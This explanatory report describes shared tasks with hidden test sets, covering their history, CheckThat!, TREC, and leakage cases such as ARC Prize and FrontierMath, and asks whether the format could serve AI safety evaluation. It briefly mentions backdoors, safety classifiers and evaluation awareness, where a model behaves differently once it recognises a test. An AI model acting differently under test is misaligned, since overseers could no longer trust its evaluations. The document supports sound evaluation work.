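# Shared tasks with hidden test sets as a model for AI safety evaluation

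## What is a shared task, and how does it differ from a public leaderboard?

A shared task is an organised, time-limited evaluation in which several teams submit systems to solve one defined problem and the organisers score them all on common data. Other fields call this a challenge, a benchmark or an evaluation campaign. The format is used mainly in research on speech and language technology, where the earliest examples date from the 1980s. Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks*, describe shared tasks as community-organised challenges or competitions, and counted 67 of them at three large natural language processing (NLP) conferences in 2020.

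In a shared task, the organisers define the problem, hold the test data and score the participating teams' systems. CheckThat!, for example, is a yearly group of shared tasks on automated fact-checking, run within CLEF, the Conference and Labs of the Evaluation Forum.

The first part is the task definition. In CheckThat! Lab's *Task 1* for 2026, a system receives a social media post that mentions a scientific paper without linking to it, and must find that paper in a fixed collection of 10,000. One sample post reports that, according to the New England Journal of Medicine, the Pfizer vaccine is about 90% effective against the Delta variant of the coronavirus. The right answer is the journal's article on vaccine effectiveness against Delta.

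Organisers also need a metric, a rule that turns a system's answers into a number. Task 1 uses mean reciprocal rank at 5 (MRR@5). For each post, the system returns a ranked list of five candidate papers. It earns 1 if the right paper is first, 1/2 if it is second, and so on down to 1/5 if it is fifth. It earns 0 if the right paper is not on the list. The score is the average over all posts. For example, if the right paper is first for one post, second for another, fifth for a third and missing for a fourth, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0) / 4 = 0.425.

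A system can score well on a shared task's metric without fully doing what the organisers want. In CheckThat! Lab's *Task 3*, systems write a whole fact-checking article from a claim, its verdict and evidence documents. The score is the mean of four automatic measures, three for citations and one for agreement with a human fact-checker's article. Galat and Rizoiu (2026) report in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* that they placed second among 11 teams with a program that fills in sentence templates. All three of their attempts to have a language model draft the prose scored lower, and they concede that templates do not produce the fluent writing that fact-checking journalism needs.

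Scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, a reference system (usually a simple one) that the organisers supply and score alongside the teams' entries. The Task 3 baseline scored 0.272. Of the 11 teams, the winner scored 0.546 and one, in last place, scored below the baseline at 0.220.

### Why the test data must be new to the system

Suppose a team has 1,000 claims with known verdicts, half true and half false, and builds a program that stores every claim with its verdict and answers "false" to any claim it hasn't stored. The program gets all 1,000 stored claims right but only 100 of 200 new claims, again half true and half false, which is no better than chance. A rival team's program uses a rough rule that gets 800 of the original claims and 156 of the new ones right. The memorising program therefore leads by 20 percentage points on the original claims (100% to 80%) but trails by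 28 on the new ones (50% to 78%). Only the scores on new claims indicate how the programs would do in use, where nearly every claim is new.

Organisers therefore split their data into three sets. Participants build their systems on the training set, then tune and check them on the development set, which is also labelled. The hidden test set contains items that participants cannot see before scoring, or whose correct answers they cannot see. For the English part of Task 1, the organisers used 14,977 posts for training, 3,905 for development and 6,076 for the test.

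The development set needs to be separate from the test set because teams use it to choose between versions of their systems. A team that tries twenty versions and keeps the best will tend to keep one that happens to suit those items, so its development score will tend to be a little too high. Bhuyan and Deka (2026), in *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026*, compared several retrieval models and settings on the development data for Task 1 and chose a system that scored 0.5862 there but 0.5565 on the hidden test set. They attribute part of the drop to harder test items. That is possible, but Schreieder, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026*, who finished first of 37 teams, also chose their system on development data, and their score fell only from 0.7648 to 0.7628.

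### From registration to workshop

Organisers start work long before participants hear of the task. SemEval, a yearly series of shared tasks on the meaning of language, picks its tasks by expert review. For the 2026 round, SemEval (2025) asked for proposals by 31 March 2025. The review criteria included whether the data would be of high quality and whether human annotators would agree on the answers. Organisers had an internal deadline of 1 December to finish the test data, and testing began on 10 January 2026.

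For participants in CheckThat! 2026 the year ran as follows, according to Struß (2026), in *CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab -- 2nd Call for Participation*.

Registration opened in November 2025. It gives the organisers a list of teams to send corrections to and lets them set conditions. For Task 1, teams also had to fill in a declaration of commitment before they could download the data. Sample material came out in December so that teams could check the format and decide whether to enter. Training data followed between December and February, which left at least two months to build systems. Task 1 had a separate submission site for this development phase, where teams could make practice submissions that did not count towards the final results.

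Registration was due to close on 23 April 2026, but CLEF kept it open until 1 May. On 24 April the organisers released the test sets without the answers. Participants had until 7 May to submit their runs, which are the files of answers that their systems produce for the test items. Two weeks is enough time to process several thousand items and fix a crash or two, but organisers keep the window short so that participants have little time to study the items and rebuild a system around them. Dates sometimes slip. Galat and Rizoiu report that the test phase for Task 3 closed on 10 May and that the organisers published the ranking on 14 May.

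Participants had until 28 May to submit working notes, CLEF's name for system description papers, which describe each participant's method and results. Review ran from 29 May to 27 June, and authors had to submit final versions by 6 July. Meanwhile, the organisers were writing their overview paper, which covers the task, the data, the results and what they show. CheckThat! Lab's *CLEF 2026* (2025) set deadlines of 8 June for a condensed overview and 6 July for the final copy of the full one.

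An overview paper is worth writing because the people who write it can examine all the systems together. In 2026, NTCIR, an evaluation series based in Japan, ran a task on checking claims in scientific papers. The test items came in pairs, each matching one claim with two versions of the evidence. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (2026) reports that the organisers read the system descriptions and found that the six top-ranked systems had all exploited the pairing, typically by giving the two versions opposite labels. The rules did not forbid this, and nobody could have seen it from the ranking.

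The schedule ended with the conference in Jena, from 21 to 24 September, ten months after registration opened. Teams that had worked separately on the same problem could compare their work there.

### Four differences from a public leaderboard

A static public leaderboard is an ongoing ranking on a fixed test set that anyone can download and run. It looks similar to a shared task at first glance because both have a task, a metric and a list of scores.

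Shared tasks and public leaderboards differ first in who runs the test. A developer who downloads a public test set usually runs it in-house, with its own prompts and its own harness (the software that feeds test items to a system, enforces the rules and records the outputs), and then reports its own score. In a shared task, the organisers compute every score with the same scorer. This matters most when the scorer has a bug. During CheckThat! Task 3, the organisers corrected the code that reads citations, and the citation score of Galat and Rizoiu's system fell from 0.389 to 0.299. The ranking remained a fair comparison because the organisers rescored all 11 teams with the corrected code. On a leaderboard of self-reported results, scores from old and new versions of a scorer can appear together for years. Organisers are not always neutral, though. Parra Escartín and colleagues point out that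 some enter their own tasks, with privileged access to the test data.

Shared tasks and public leaderboards also differ in who can see the test items and answers. Anyone can read a public test set, including its answers, and its text can end up in the data that developers use to train language models. Through this contamination, an honest developer can unintentionally produce a model that resembles the memorising program above. Shared-task organisers withhold the answers, and sometimes the items too. SemEval's reviewers ask whether later researchers will be able to evaluate on the same data after the event, but once organisers release the answers for that purpose, the test set is no longer hidden. Recurring tasks therefore need new items. In *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) took the claims for their task on numerical claims from the previous year's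 edition but promised new test sets "to avoid leakage".

Nobody can limit how often a developer uses a public test set, so it can score fifty versions in private and publish only the best. Shared tasks restrict this in different ways. Touché, a CLEF lab on argumentation, allows each team one approach per sub-task in its 2026 task on extracting causal statements. CheckThat! Task 3 allowed unlimited submissions but hid the leaderboard until the test phase ended. Its written rules counted only a team's last valid entry, but Galat and Rizoiu, who entered six versions partly as a hedge, describe the rule as counting each team's highest-scoring entry. A team benefits from submitting varied entries if the best one counts, but has to settle on one version if only the last counts. Under either rule, hiding the scores prevents adaptive overfitting, in which a score rises because participants used earlier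 scores on the same test set to choose what to submit next.

A leaderboard entry can consist of a name and a number, but CLEF's instructions for working notes require at least the objectives of the experiments, the approach, the resources used, the results, an analysis of them and ideas for future work. A ranking would not have recorded the finding in Sinha and Shrestha's working notes, *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), that splitting claims into smaller sub-claims, a method that had looked promising in earlier research, lowered their combined score from 41.88 to 39.68. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs TREC, a long-standing series on search technology. According to its *Call for Participation* for 2026, NIST publishes every submitted result under the name of the organisation that sent it and bars participants from making advertising claims based on their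 results.

Teams do not always submit a system description paper, even when a shared task requires one. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab* (2025) reports that 177 teams registered for CheckThat!, 83 took part and 54 submitted a system description paper. About a third of the systems in that year's rankings therefore had no published explanation from their makers.

### Testing a safety tool and testing a model

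A safety property is a trait of a system that affects whether it causes harm, such as refusing dangerous requests, resisting manipulation or containing no backdoor (a hidden trigger an attacker has planted to change the system's behavior). There are two kinds of safety test, which are easy to confuse.

In one kind of shared task, the system under test is a safety tool, such as a filter that flags dangerous requests or a detector that looks for backdoors. In 2026, PAN, a CLEF lab on digital text forensics, asked participants to build classifiers that judge whether a language model's written reasoning is safe. The organisers compared the classifiers' verdicts with labels they already held. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) reports that the best of seven teams achieved a macro F1 score of 0.75 out of a possible 1. Macro F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and gives every category equal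 weight. The team that came first of nine at identifying the source of a text entered a different system in the safety task and came third, with a score of 0.66.

In the other kind, the system under test is the model itself, and the organisers measure how it behaves. They might send it 500 dangerous requests and count how many it refuses. Even if the model refuses them all, its filter may be useless, and a filter that catches 95% of dangerous requests may sit in front of a model that would have answered them.

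Shared tasks suit tools such as detectors, whose verdicts can be marked right or wrong against a label, as retrieved papers can. A detector also cannot act differently because someone is testing it. The format fits model behaviour less well because that behaviour seldom comes with an answer key, so someone has to judge, for example, whether a long reply was harmful. A capable model may also show evaluation awareness, meaning it can tell a test from ordinary use and may behave differently in the two.

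The great majority of shared tasks have tested tools and skills. CLEF's *Labs* lists 16 labs for 2026, on subjects including detecting sexist messages, identifying animals and plants, translating puns and matching people to jobs. Even the labs concerned with harm, such as those on sexism and disinformation, score software that finds harmful content in what people post. ELOQUENT comes closest to testing models in their own right because it evaluates generative language models, but its stated concern is their quality and usefulness. Using the format to test how models behave is therefore a further step, and a good record in fact-checking or search does not show that it will work. It remains an open question whether hidden tests, run by organisers on a fixed schedule and followed by written reports, could give more rigorous and more comparable results on safety than static public leaderboards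 do.

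## Why did language technology adopt the format, and what did it gain?

Language technology adopted shared tasks because the people who funded the research had stopped trusting its results. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Labs, criticised speech recognition in a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and wrote that glamour and deceit blinded researchers as much as their funders. Government funding for machine translation largely stopped after the ALPAC report. Speech recognition received funding for one more large programme in the early 1970s, then little until the mid-1980s.

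Researchers were partly responsible for the loss of this trust. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall that at the end of each round of funding the field would declare its problems solved and propose something more ambitious. When Church was about to publish a program in 1988 that labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on, colleagues wrongly told him that this problem and all of syntax had already been solved.

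Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US defence research agency, restarted the funding in the mid-1980s by building his programme around evaluation. According to Church and Hestness, no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. Wayne still had to persuade both the defence department and the researchers. Sceptics in the department borrowed Pierce's comparison and objected that you can't turn water into gasoline, whatever you measure. Richard Schwartz, a speech researcher at the contractor BBN, complained that it was like being back in first grade, where the teacher tells you exactly what to do and then tests you over and over.

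### The first test, in March 1987

The programme eventually worked roughly as described in the usual account, which owes most to the linguist Mark Liberman. NIST scored every system on data it had withheld, and participants had to disclose their methods. But the first test was much looser. David Pallett, who ran it, worked at the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was called until 1988. In a 1985 article he had argued that nobody could yet specify a test that fully characterised a speech recogniser, but that tests on widely available data with documented procedures would still give useful if limited information.

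*Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) describes what followed. Texas Instruments recorded people reading sentences from a naval planning task. The bureau picked 100 recordings for systems meant to work with any speaker and another 100 for systems trained on a particular speaker's voice. It sent them to BBN and Carnegie Mellon University in the last week of February, for a meeting in March. The original plan was to use 1,200 recordings of each kind, but the computers were too slow. Three people also visited both sites to read 30 sentences each aloud, and in half an hour the systems processed between three and five of them.

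The recordings were new to the participants, but both sites already had the full pool of 2,200 sentences from which the test sentences came. Some participants had fitted their grammars (the rules about which word sequences are possible) to that pool. Pallett also let participants rerun the test material to compare different methods, and acknowledged that such extensive reuse amounts to training on the test material.

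Each site also scored itself with its own software. Pallett's rules settled many details, such as counting "Hong Kong" as one word and "Bering Strait" as two, but they left gaps. Sites had to report the percentage of spoken words that the system recognised, but reporting the number of extra words was optional. If a speaker said "list all ships" and the system printed "list all the old ships", it would therefore score 100% on words, although the sentence would count as wrong. After the meeting, the bureau collected the results for analysis and used them to compare scoring programs.

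Participants kept running the tests on their own machines for years. *Information Technology Measurement and Testing Activities at NIST*, a 2001 account, describes NIST preparing the test sets and developers sending back their results. The early speech programme withheld the data until test day but did not keep it from participants altogether.

### Why it worked

Liberman's explanation for the programme's success, as Church and Hestness relay it, starts with the funders. A good demonstration could not conceal a system's failure on new data, so an agency could start a project without fear of the glamour and deceit Pierce had described. It could then keep the project going because it could track the error rate from year to year, and a falling error rate is easy to show to whoever approves the next budget.

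Researchers also benefited in a less expected way. Once they had the data and the scoring code, they could make a change, score it and keep it if the score improved, a procedure called hill climbing. People who had objected to two tests a year began testing their own systems every hour. Schwartz's complaint described the tests fairly, but researchers found them useful.

A research culture also grew up around the tests, and groups joined it without funding from the programme. Liberman gives the example of an early round of TREC, the search evaluation, in which four sites had funding and 40 laboratories took part. According to a talk abstract published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), the tests across DARPA's programme began as insurance against fraud but may have mattered most because they lowered the barriers to entry and sped up communication between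 researchers.

These explanations all come from people close to the programme, and they are hard to test separately. The explanation about fraud is the most secure because it follows from how the test works. The others depend on what researchers would have done without it.

### How the format spread

*Shared-task Evaluations in HLT* (Belz and Kilgarriff, 2006) lists 17 evaluation efforts in language technology that started between 1987 and 2005. MUC, on extracting facts from text, ran from 1987 to 1998 and came to define its subject. TREC followed in 1992, and CoNLL, which concentrated on learning algorithms, in 1999. Senseval began in 1998 with the problem of deciding which sense of an ambiguous word a writer intends, and later became SemEval. WMT, a yearly shared task on machine translation, is not on the list because it started in 2006.

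The US government sponsored five of the eight listed efforts that began before 1999, but only one of the nine that began later. Professional societies, the European Union and the Portuguese government paid for most of the rest. The list is a small selection with an admitted bias towards English, so the exact counts don't mean much, but by the 2000s the format clearly no longer depended on the agency that had invented it.

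Some attempts failed, and the failures help show which parts of the format matter. PARSEVAL (1991) gave researchers a metric for parsing, the analysis of sentence structure, but no recurring event. When they lost faith in the metric, there was no committee to replace it. An unrelated 1994 plan, also called SemEval, never reached the testing stage because researchers with different theories could not agree on what a system should produce. Belz and Kilgarriff conclude that a campaign needs a simple first task that people recognise as their own, a regular meeting, and a committee that owns the task and can change it.

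In 1990 Wayne asked Donna Harman of NIST to help build a large test collection for a DARPA programme. She built it, then suggested releasing it to everyone and holding a workshop to compare results, which became the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). Before that, the largest collection in common use had about 12,000 documents, according to *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010). The first TREC collection had about 750,000.

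A collection of that size has no ready-made answer key. With 50 queries, judging every document would take 37.5 million relevance decisions. TREC's judges look only at the documents that participating systems put forward, a method that Church and Hestness call post hoc judging. Participants therefore help build the test they are taking, and a wider range of systems should turn up more of the relevant documents. But nobody knows how many relevant documents all the systems missed, so organisers have to make an assumption about the unjudged ones.

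### What TREC was worth

NIST commissioned the research institute RTI to estimate the value of TREC. Rowe and colleagues carried out the study using contingent valuation, a survey method in which people state directly how much a resource is worth to them. The study compared TREC with a world in which neither it nor public support for it had ever existed. Of the 404 people who responded, the estimates are based on the 93 who worked in the United States.

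Between 1991 and 2009, TREC cost its sponsors about $29 million and its users about $1 million. Survey respondents' answers implied benefits of $105 million to their own organisations, or $153 million when extended to similar organisations that had not answered. Rowe and colleagues discounted later costs and benefits at 7% a year and estimated a benefit of $3.35 to $5.07 for every dollar spent. These figures cover benefits to researchers, not to the public who use search engines.

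The ratio has become a standard argument for the programme. NIST's *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC)*, a set of slides, quotes it alongside a statement by IBM that taking part had helped to improve its products. The ratio is weaker evidence than its precision to two decimal places suggests. About 83% of the US respondents had attended a TREC workshop, and people who found TREC useful were probably more likely to answer a survey about it. The company side of the estimate comes from 28 people, although their employers accounted for 58% of US companies' spending on search research. NIST justified surveying researchers by saying they were best placed to judge whether TREC had affected their work. That is reasonable, but it doesn't make them good at estimating, in money, what would have happened without TREC.

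The study's boldest claim is that TREC produced much of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009. Survey respondents estimated that the time people needed to find what they wanted fell by about half over that period, and credited TREC with 32% of the improvement. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC to the same researchers for reviving the field, but said its influence on web search had weakened from the early 2000s because its collections had not kept up with those that search companies were using. That covers most of the decade in question, and Varian was better placed to know than most of the people surveyed.

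The study also summarizes a more direct test by Buckley, Singhal and Mitra, who ran each year's improvements in search on the original 1992 collection, so that the test stayed the same while the systems changed. Most systems improved significantly between 1992 and 1997, and their own improved by 20 to 25% a year on one of the main tasks. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with a collection that everyone had been using for five years, but gains this large are hard to explain by familiarity alone.

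Respondents to the survey also rated how important each part of TREC was to their research. Among those who had used each part, 85% rated the test collections very important and 82% the evaluation methods, compared with 66% for the papers and 55% for the workshops. A static public leaderboard can also provide a test collection and a metric, so the parts that respondents rated highest do not distinguish a shared task from a leaderboard.

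### The dispute over language generation

Natural language generation (NLG) covers programs that write text, such as a weather forecast from a table of measurements. By 2006 it was one of the few areas of language technology without a shared task. Belz and Kilgarriff wanted one. They described NLG as a shrinking field with almost no commercial use, where researchers rarely built on earlier results, and they noted that shared tasks had brought progress and new participants to other areas.

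Donia Scott and Johanna Moore thought that copying the other fields would do damage. Their paper *An NLG evaluation competition?* (2006) gave eight reasons for caution, most of which stem from the difficulty of defining the task. A speech recogniser should return the words in a recording, but a language generation system might start from stock prices, a medical database or a logical formula, and many different texts could be good answers.

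Whatever input the organisers choose will limit the theories that anyone can test, which is why Scott and Moore warned of "stifling science". For example, researchers who work on speech need to know which information in each sentence is new to the reader, so that they can put the stress in the right place. They can't test their ideas if the organisers leave this out. But including it excludes researchers whose theories have no place for it, or who lack the software to produce it.

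They also distrusted the metrics. Machine translation had come to rely on BLEU, which scores a translation by how many short word sequences it shares with human translations of the same text, but new research was finding that BLEU did not track human judgement well for high-quality text. They gave DARPA's Communicator programme as an example of an expensive failure. NIST had evaluated nine of the programme's spoken dialogue systems on the same task, and they wrote that many researchers would say the field had learned virtually nothing about how to build better ones.

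Belz and Kilgarriff had anticipated the input problem. They proposed using inputs that already exist, such as the measurements behind a weather forecast, and letting each team convert them into whatever form its theory required. The argument continued at a 2007 workshop, whose 15 position papers Dale and White (2007) collected in *Workshop on Shared Tasks and Comparative Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*. Belz pointed out in her position paper that only two sets of results compared independently built generation systems, so nobody knew which techniques generally worked better. She thought there was little risk in trying shared tasks, because they can be cheap and unpopular ones tend to disappear.

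Byron, Koller and colleagues proposed a challenge that would avoid several of the objections. A system would give a person written or spoken instructions for completing a task in a simulated 3D world. Organisers would measure whether people finished and how long they took, so the test would need no model answer. Teams could use any internal representation. Organisers would not name an official winner, and the workshop afterwards would focus on what had worked.

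Later events partly supported both sides. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, recalls that shared tasks had become an accepted part of the field by 2010, when many of the 37 papers at its main conference were submissions to them. Reiter had proposed a shared task with Belz in 2006, so he is not a neutral witness, but this much is a matter of record. Belz was right that the field could find tasks to share. Reiter's example, the GREC challenge, was on choosing how to refer to a person or thing in a text. This is a small part of writing a text, and the 2007 position papers had already identified it as a subject with enough common ground. Nobody had solved the general problem of input that worried Scott and Moore.

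Scott and Moore were largely right about metrics. Reiter reports that most of language technology settled for automatic scores, but that generation researchers insisted on human evaluation and had evidence that the scores were unreliable for their purposes. Belz was still working on the problem in 2014, when she and Hastie wrote in *A Comparative Evaluation Methodology for NLG in Interactive Systems* that the field had no agreed terminology or method for evaluating generation in interactive systems. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2023) found that methods of evaluating generated text still had many well-known flaws and that researchers seldom adopted better ones.

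There is less evidence of the promised growth. By Reiter's counts, the field's conference had 38 papers in 2000, 37 in 2010 and 46 in 2020, while the larger conferences in language technology grew exponentially. Generation research also appears elsewhere, so one conference is only a rough measure, but there is no sign of a large influx of newcomers.

### Was it the format, or data and computing power?

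Speech recognition, translation and search all improved greatly after they adopted shared tasks. In the same decades, computers became thousands of times faster, and text and recordings became plentiful. Nobody tested how a field would have done with the same data and computers but no shared tasks, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the shared tasks.

Machine translation offers one partial comparison. It had a NIST evaluation from 1994, but Belz and Kilgarriff date its revival to 2001, when BLEU arrived. They credit methods that learn from large bodies of text with transforming the subject. Those methods go back to a 1990 paper by Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM, which Reiter calls perhaps the most important of its year. It had none of the comparisons between systems that reviewers now expect. So the central idea did not come out of a shared task, but testing seems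 to have sped up its development. Once BLEU could score a translation in seconds, researchers let the computer adjust a system's settings to raise the score, and Church and Hestness were surprised at how well this worked.

Language generation adopted shared tasks late, and its biggest improvement came from large language models, which owe far more to general training on huge amounts of text than to any generation challenge. Communicator also suggests a weak link between shared tasks and progress, since it had a common task and a NIST evaluation but, in Scott and Moore's view, achieved little with them.

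But the shared tasks produced much of the data, so data and format are not really rival explanations. Harman's collection existed because DARPA wanted to run an evaluation. In *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*, Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) explain that the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes recordings and texts to researchers, started in 1992 because a shortage of shareable data was holding the field back. By then, DARPA had made common data part of how it managed research. Shared tasks probably helped the field use data and computing power sooner and with less self-deception. Most of the ideas came from elsewhere, and the size of the shared tasks' contribution is unknown.

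Shared tasks may also have had a drawback. Church helped bring measurement back into the study of language in the 1990s, and he remembers wanting only to have it accepted alongside other approaches. Evaluation sections were unusual in papers in the early 1990s but standard ten years later. Church and Hestness now worry that there is little room left for anything else. They write that reviewers reward better numbers over insight and that the research literature is "turning into a giant leaderboard". This is the testimony of two experienced researchers rather than a measurement, and they also think the field is better off than it was before. But their worry matches what Scott and Moore had predicted for language generation, and Church had been on the other side of the argument.

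Church and Hestness also doubt whether test scores predict how well systems perform outside the test. Jack Godfrey, who had helped to create one of the standard speech collections, noticed a large gap between systems' performance in academic evaluations and on the tasks that sponsors in government and industry cared about. Church and Hestness call this Godfrey's gap. They attribute much of it to drawing training and test data from the same source, when real users arrive later and talk about different things. A hidden test set does not close the gap if its items come from the same source as the training data. TREC partly addressed the problem by continuing to add tasks, such as video, spam and the search for documents in lawsuits. Many of the experts whom Rowe and colleagues interviewed thought TREC would stay worth the money only if it kept adding tasks.

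## How is a test set kept hidden, and how does it leak?

Organisers can hide a test set's answers, its questions or both. Hiding the answers is easy, but hiding the questions is harder because the system being tested has to receive them. The organisers must either run the system themselves or trust the people who do.

Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, discuss how much of the test set to hide in a challenge for software that spots damaged buildings after a disaster. If developers can study the test images, they will be fairly confident that their software suits them, but a relief agency has less reason to believe the score. Hiding both the images and the labels lets the agency trust the score but leaves developers with little idea how their software will do.

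### Giving out the questions but not the answers

Organisers usually release the test items for a week or two, and participants send back their answers. CheckThat! works this way. According to Cioppa and colleagues, the PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge made this the standard format for computer vision contests. Organisers have little to do beyond labelling the data, and participants can use whatever computers and models they like.

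The weakness is that participants have the questions and could answer them by hand. The English test set for CheckThat!'s task on finding scientific papers had 6,076 posts. At a minute per post, that would take about 101 hours, which four people could share over the 13 days available. The organisers would find this hard to detect from the answers alone, although a team that did this would have to invent a method for its system description paper.

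Participants can also exploit patterns in the questions, as the top teams in NTCIR's task on scientific claims did with the pairing of the test items. Anyone who uses a commercial language model to produce answers sends the questions to that model's developer.

Organisers who want the test to outlast the event can keep the answers on a scoring server. A researcher uploads a file of predictions and gets a score back, perhaps years after the workshop. Cioppa and colleagues name CodaLab, Codabench and EvalAI as platforms for this. Somebody has to keep the server running. They also have to check who is using it so that they can limit repeated submissions, because every score reveals a little about the answers. Researchers still need the questions to make predictions, so they could answer them by hand, and they no longer have a two-week deadline.

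### Running the participants' software

In a sequestered evaluation, participants submit a working program and the organisers run it on data that never leaves their machines. The Webis research group does this with a platform called TIRA. In Webis' *Agent in the Loop*, a shared task planned for 2027, participants will build AI agents that read the papers from a shared task and write parts of the organisers' overview. TIRA will run each submitted agent offline on a virtual machine, and the participants will have no direct access to the test material. The TrojAI programme tested backdoor detectors in a similar way.

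This prevents people from reading the questions, but a submitted program can still leak them, for example by copying test items into a log file or sending them to an outside server. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that tests AI systems on abstract puzzles, therefore reads the code of outside submissions before running them, to check whether it logs sensitive data or calls unknown services. Organisers also have to be careful about returning outputs and error messages, which can contain pieces of the test.

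The organisers bear most of the burden, because they need computers to run the submissions and staff to deal with programs that worked on someone else's machine but fail on theirs. ARC Prize requires submissions to start with one click and finish within 12 hours, and may send back any that need manual help. If a program crashes on an odd test item, participants can't look at the item to find out why.

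Sequestered evaluation also excludes anyone who won't hand over their system, which usually includes the developers of the leading commercial models. Webis partly solves this problem by supplying the language models that participants' agents use, but this only works for testing the agents, not the models themselves.

The people who wrote and labelled the questions still know them. Cioppa and colleagues would reserve the term "golden sample" for test data that an independent party holds alone and never publishes, even after the evaluation. They doubt that many organisations have the money and staff to collect such data.

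### Answers that nobody has yet

Test answers cannot leak if nobody knows them until after participants have submitted their predictions. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has come close to meeting this condition since 1994. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and determining a shape in the laboratory can take months. Every two years, the organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose shapes they have just worked out but not published, or expect to work out soon. Participants predict each protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and the organisers compare the predictions with the laboratory results.

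When DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 beat the other entries by a wide margin in 2020, biologists took the result seriously because the system could not have memorised protein shapes that were in no public database.

This approach gives CASP's organisers less control over the test set. They have to use the proteins that laboratories happen to be studying, and they may have to drop one if a laboratory publishes its shape early. Participants can also get a secret shape mostly right by copying the shape of a closely related protein, if one is already in the databases.

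Forecasting tasks keep the answers better hidden, because not even the organisers know them yet. If they ask in January whether a country will hold an election by December, they only have to record the predictions and wait. The wait is the main drawback, since a test of year-long forecasts takes a year. Organisers can avoid it by asking about past events, but then the outcome may be in a model's training data, or the model may find it if it can search the web.

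*Agent in the Loop* applies the same idea to ordinary text. Webis will test agents on shared tasks still in progress, before the participants and organisers have published their papers. If a model has downloadable weights and receives no further training, the shared task must have taken place after the model's release. This is a simple and strong defence against contamination, but each test case works only for models released before it.

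### When every question goes to the developer

The arrangements above work only if participants either answer the questions on their own machines within a short time or hand over their software. Developers of closed models usually do neither. They keep the model on their own servers and let others send it prompts, so an organiser has to send the hidden questions to the company being tested. The organiser keeps the answers, but the company could save the questions, work out the answers and train its next model on them.

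ARC Prize deals with this by keeping two hidden sets. In its ARC-AGI puzzles, a system sees a few pairs of grids, must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then applies that rule to a new grid. The second version has 120 "semi-private" and 120 private tasks (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The private tasks are for a competition on the platform Kaggle, where participants submit their programs. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private tasks to stop data leaking from the fully private set (*2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024).

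ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to retain the semi-private puzzles, and accepts that some may leak anyway. It turns off web search during tests, since a model might put a puzzle into a search query, and it limits how many models it tests. It replaces the puzzles with a new version roughly once a year.

The drawback is that the strongest models take the less secure test. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the private tasks. ARC Prize's *Results* records that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, but commercial models are scored on the semi-private tasks, so nobody can use the competition results to check that score.

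These agreements depend on the developer's policies. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on the condition that it could keep all prompts and outputs for 30 days, a rule meant to prevent misuse. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests to avoid exposing its hidden tasks. ARC Prize has since published scores for the model, presumably on terms it could accept. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it offered customers a system with the same privacy as zero retention, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*.

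#### The dispute over FrontierMath

ARC Prize worries about what developers might keep. With FrontierMath, OpenAI had most of the test from the start. The research group Epoch AI announced this set of very difficult mathematics problems in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch AI did not have OpenAI's permission to say so until shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which set a record on the benchmark.

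Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems for Epoch AI's math benchmark did not know that OpenAI had funded it. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that they had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and that most believed only Epoch AI would use them.

Epoch AI wrote in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025) that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to their solutions, apart from a holdout set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. OpenAI would receive the questions in that set but not the solutions. Epoch AI could test anyone's models, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with other parties.

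Its earlier reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, was more reassuring. That reply described a holdout set that OpenAI had not seen and a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the other problems. Such an agreement is useful, but a developer could still use the problems to choose between versions of a model or to identify which branches of mathematics needed work.

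No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke the agreement, and later results give a partial check. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the three easier tiers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those and 42% of the 53 whose solutions Epoch AI had held back. Leakage would produce a gap in this direction, but this one is not statistically significant. The standard error of the difference is about 7.5 percentage points, so the gap would need to be about 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A holdout set of 53 problems can therefore reveal a large advantage from leakage but not a modest one.

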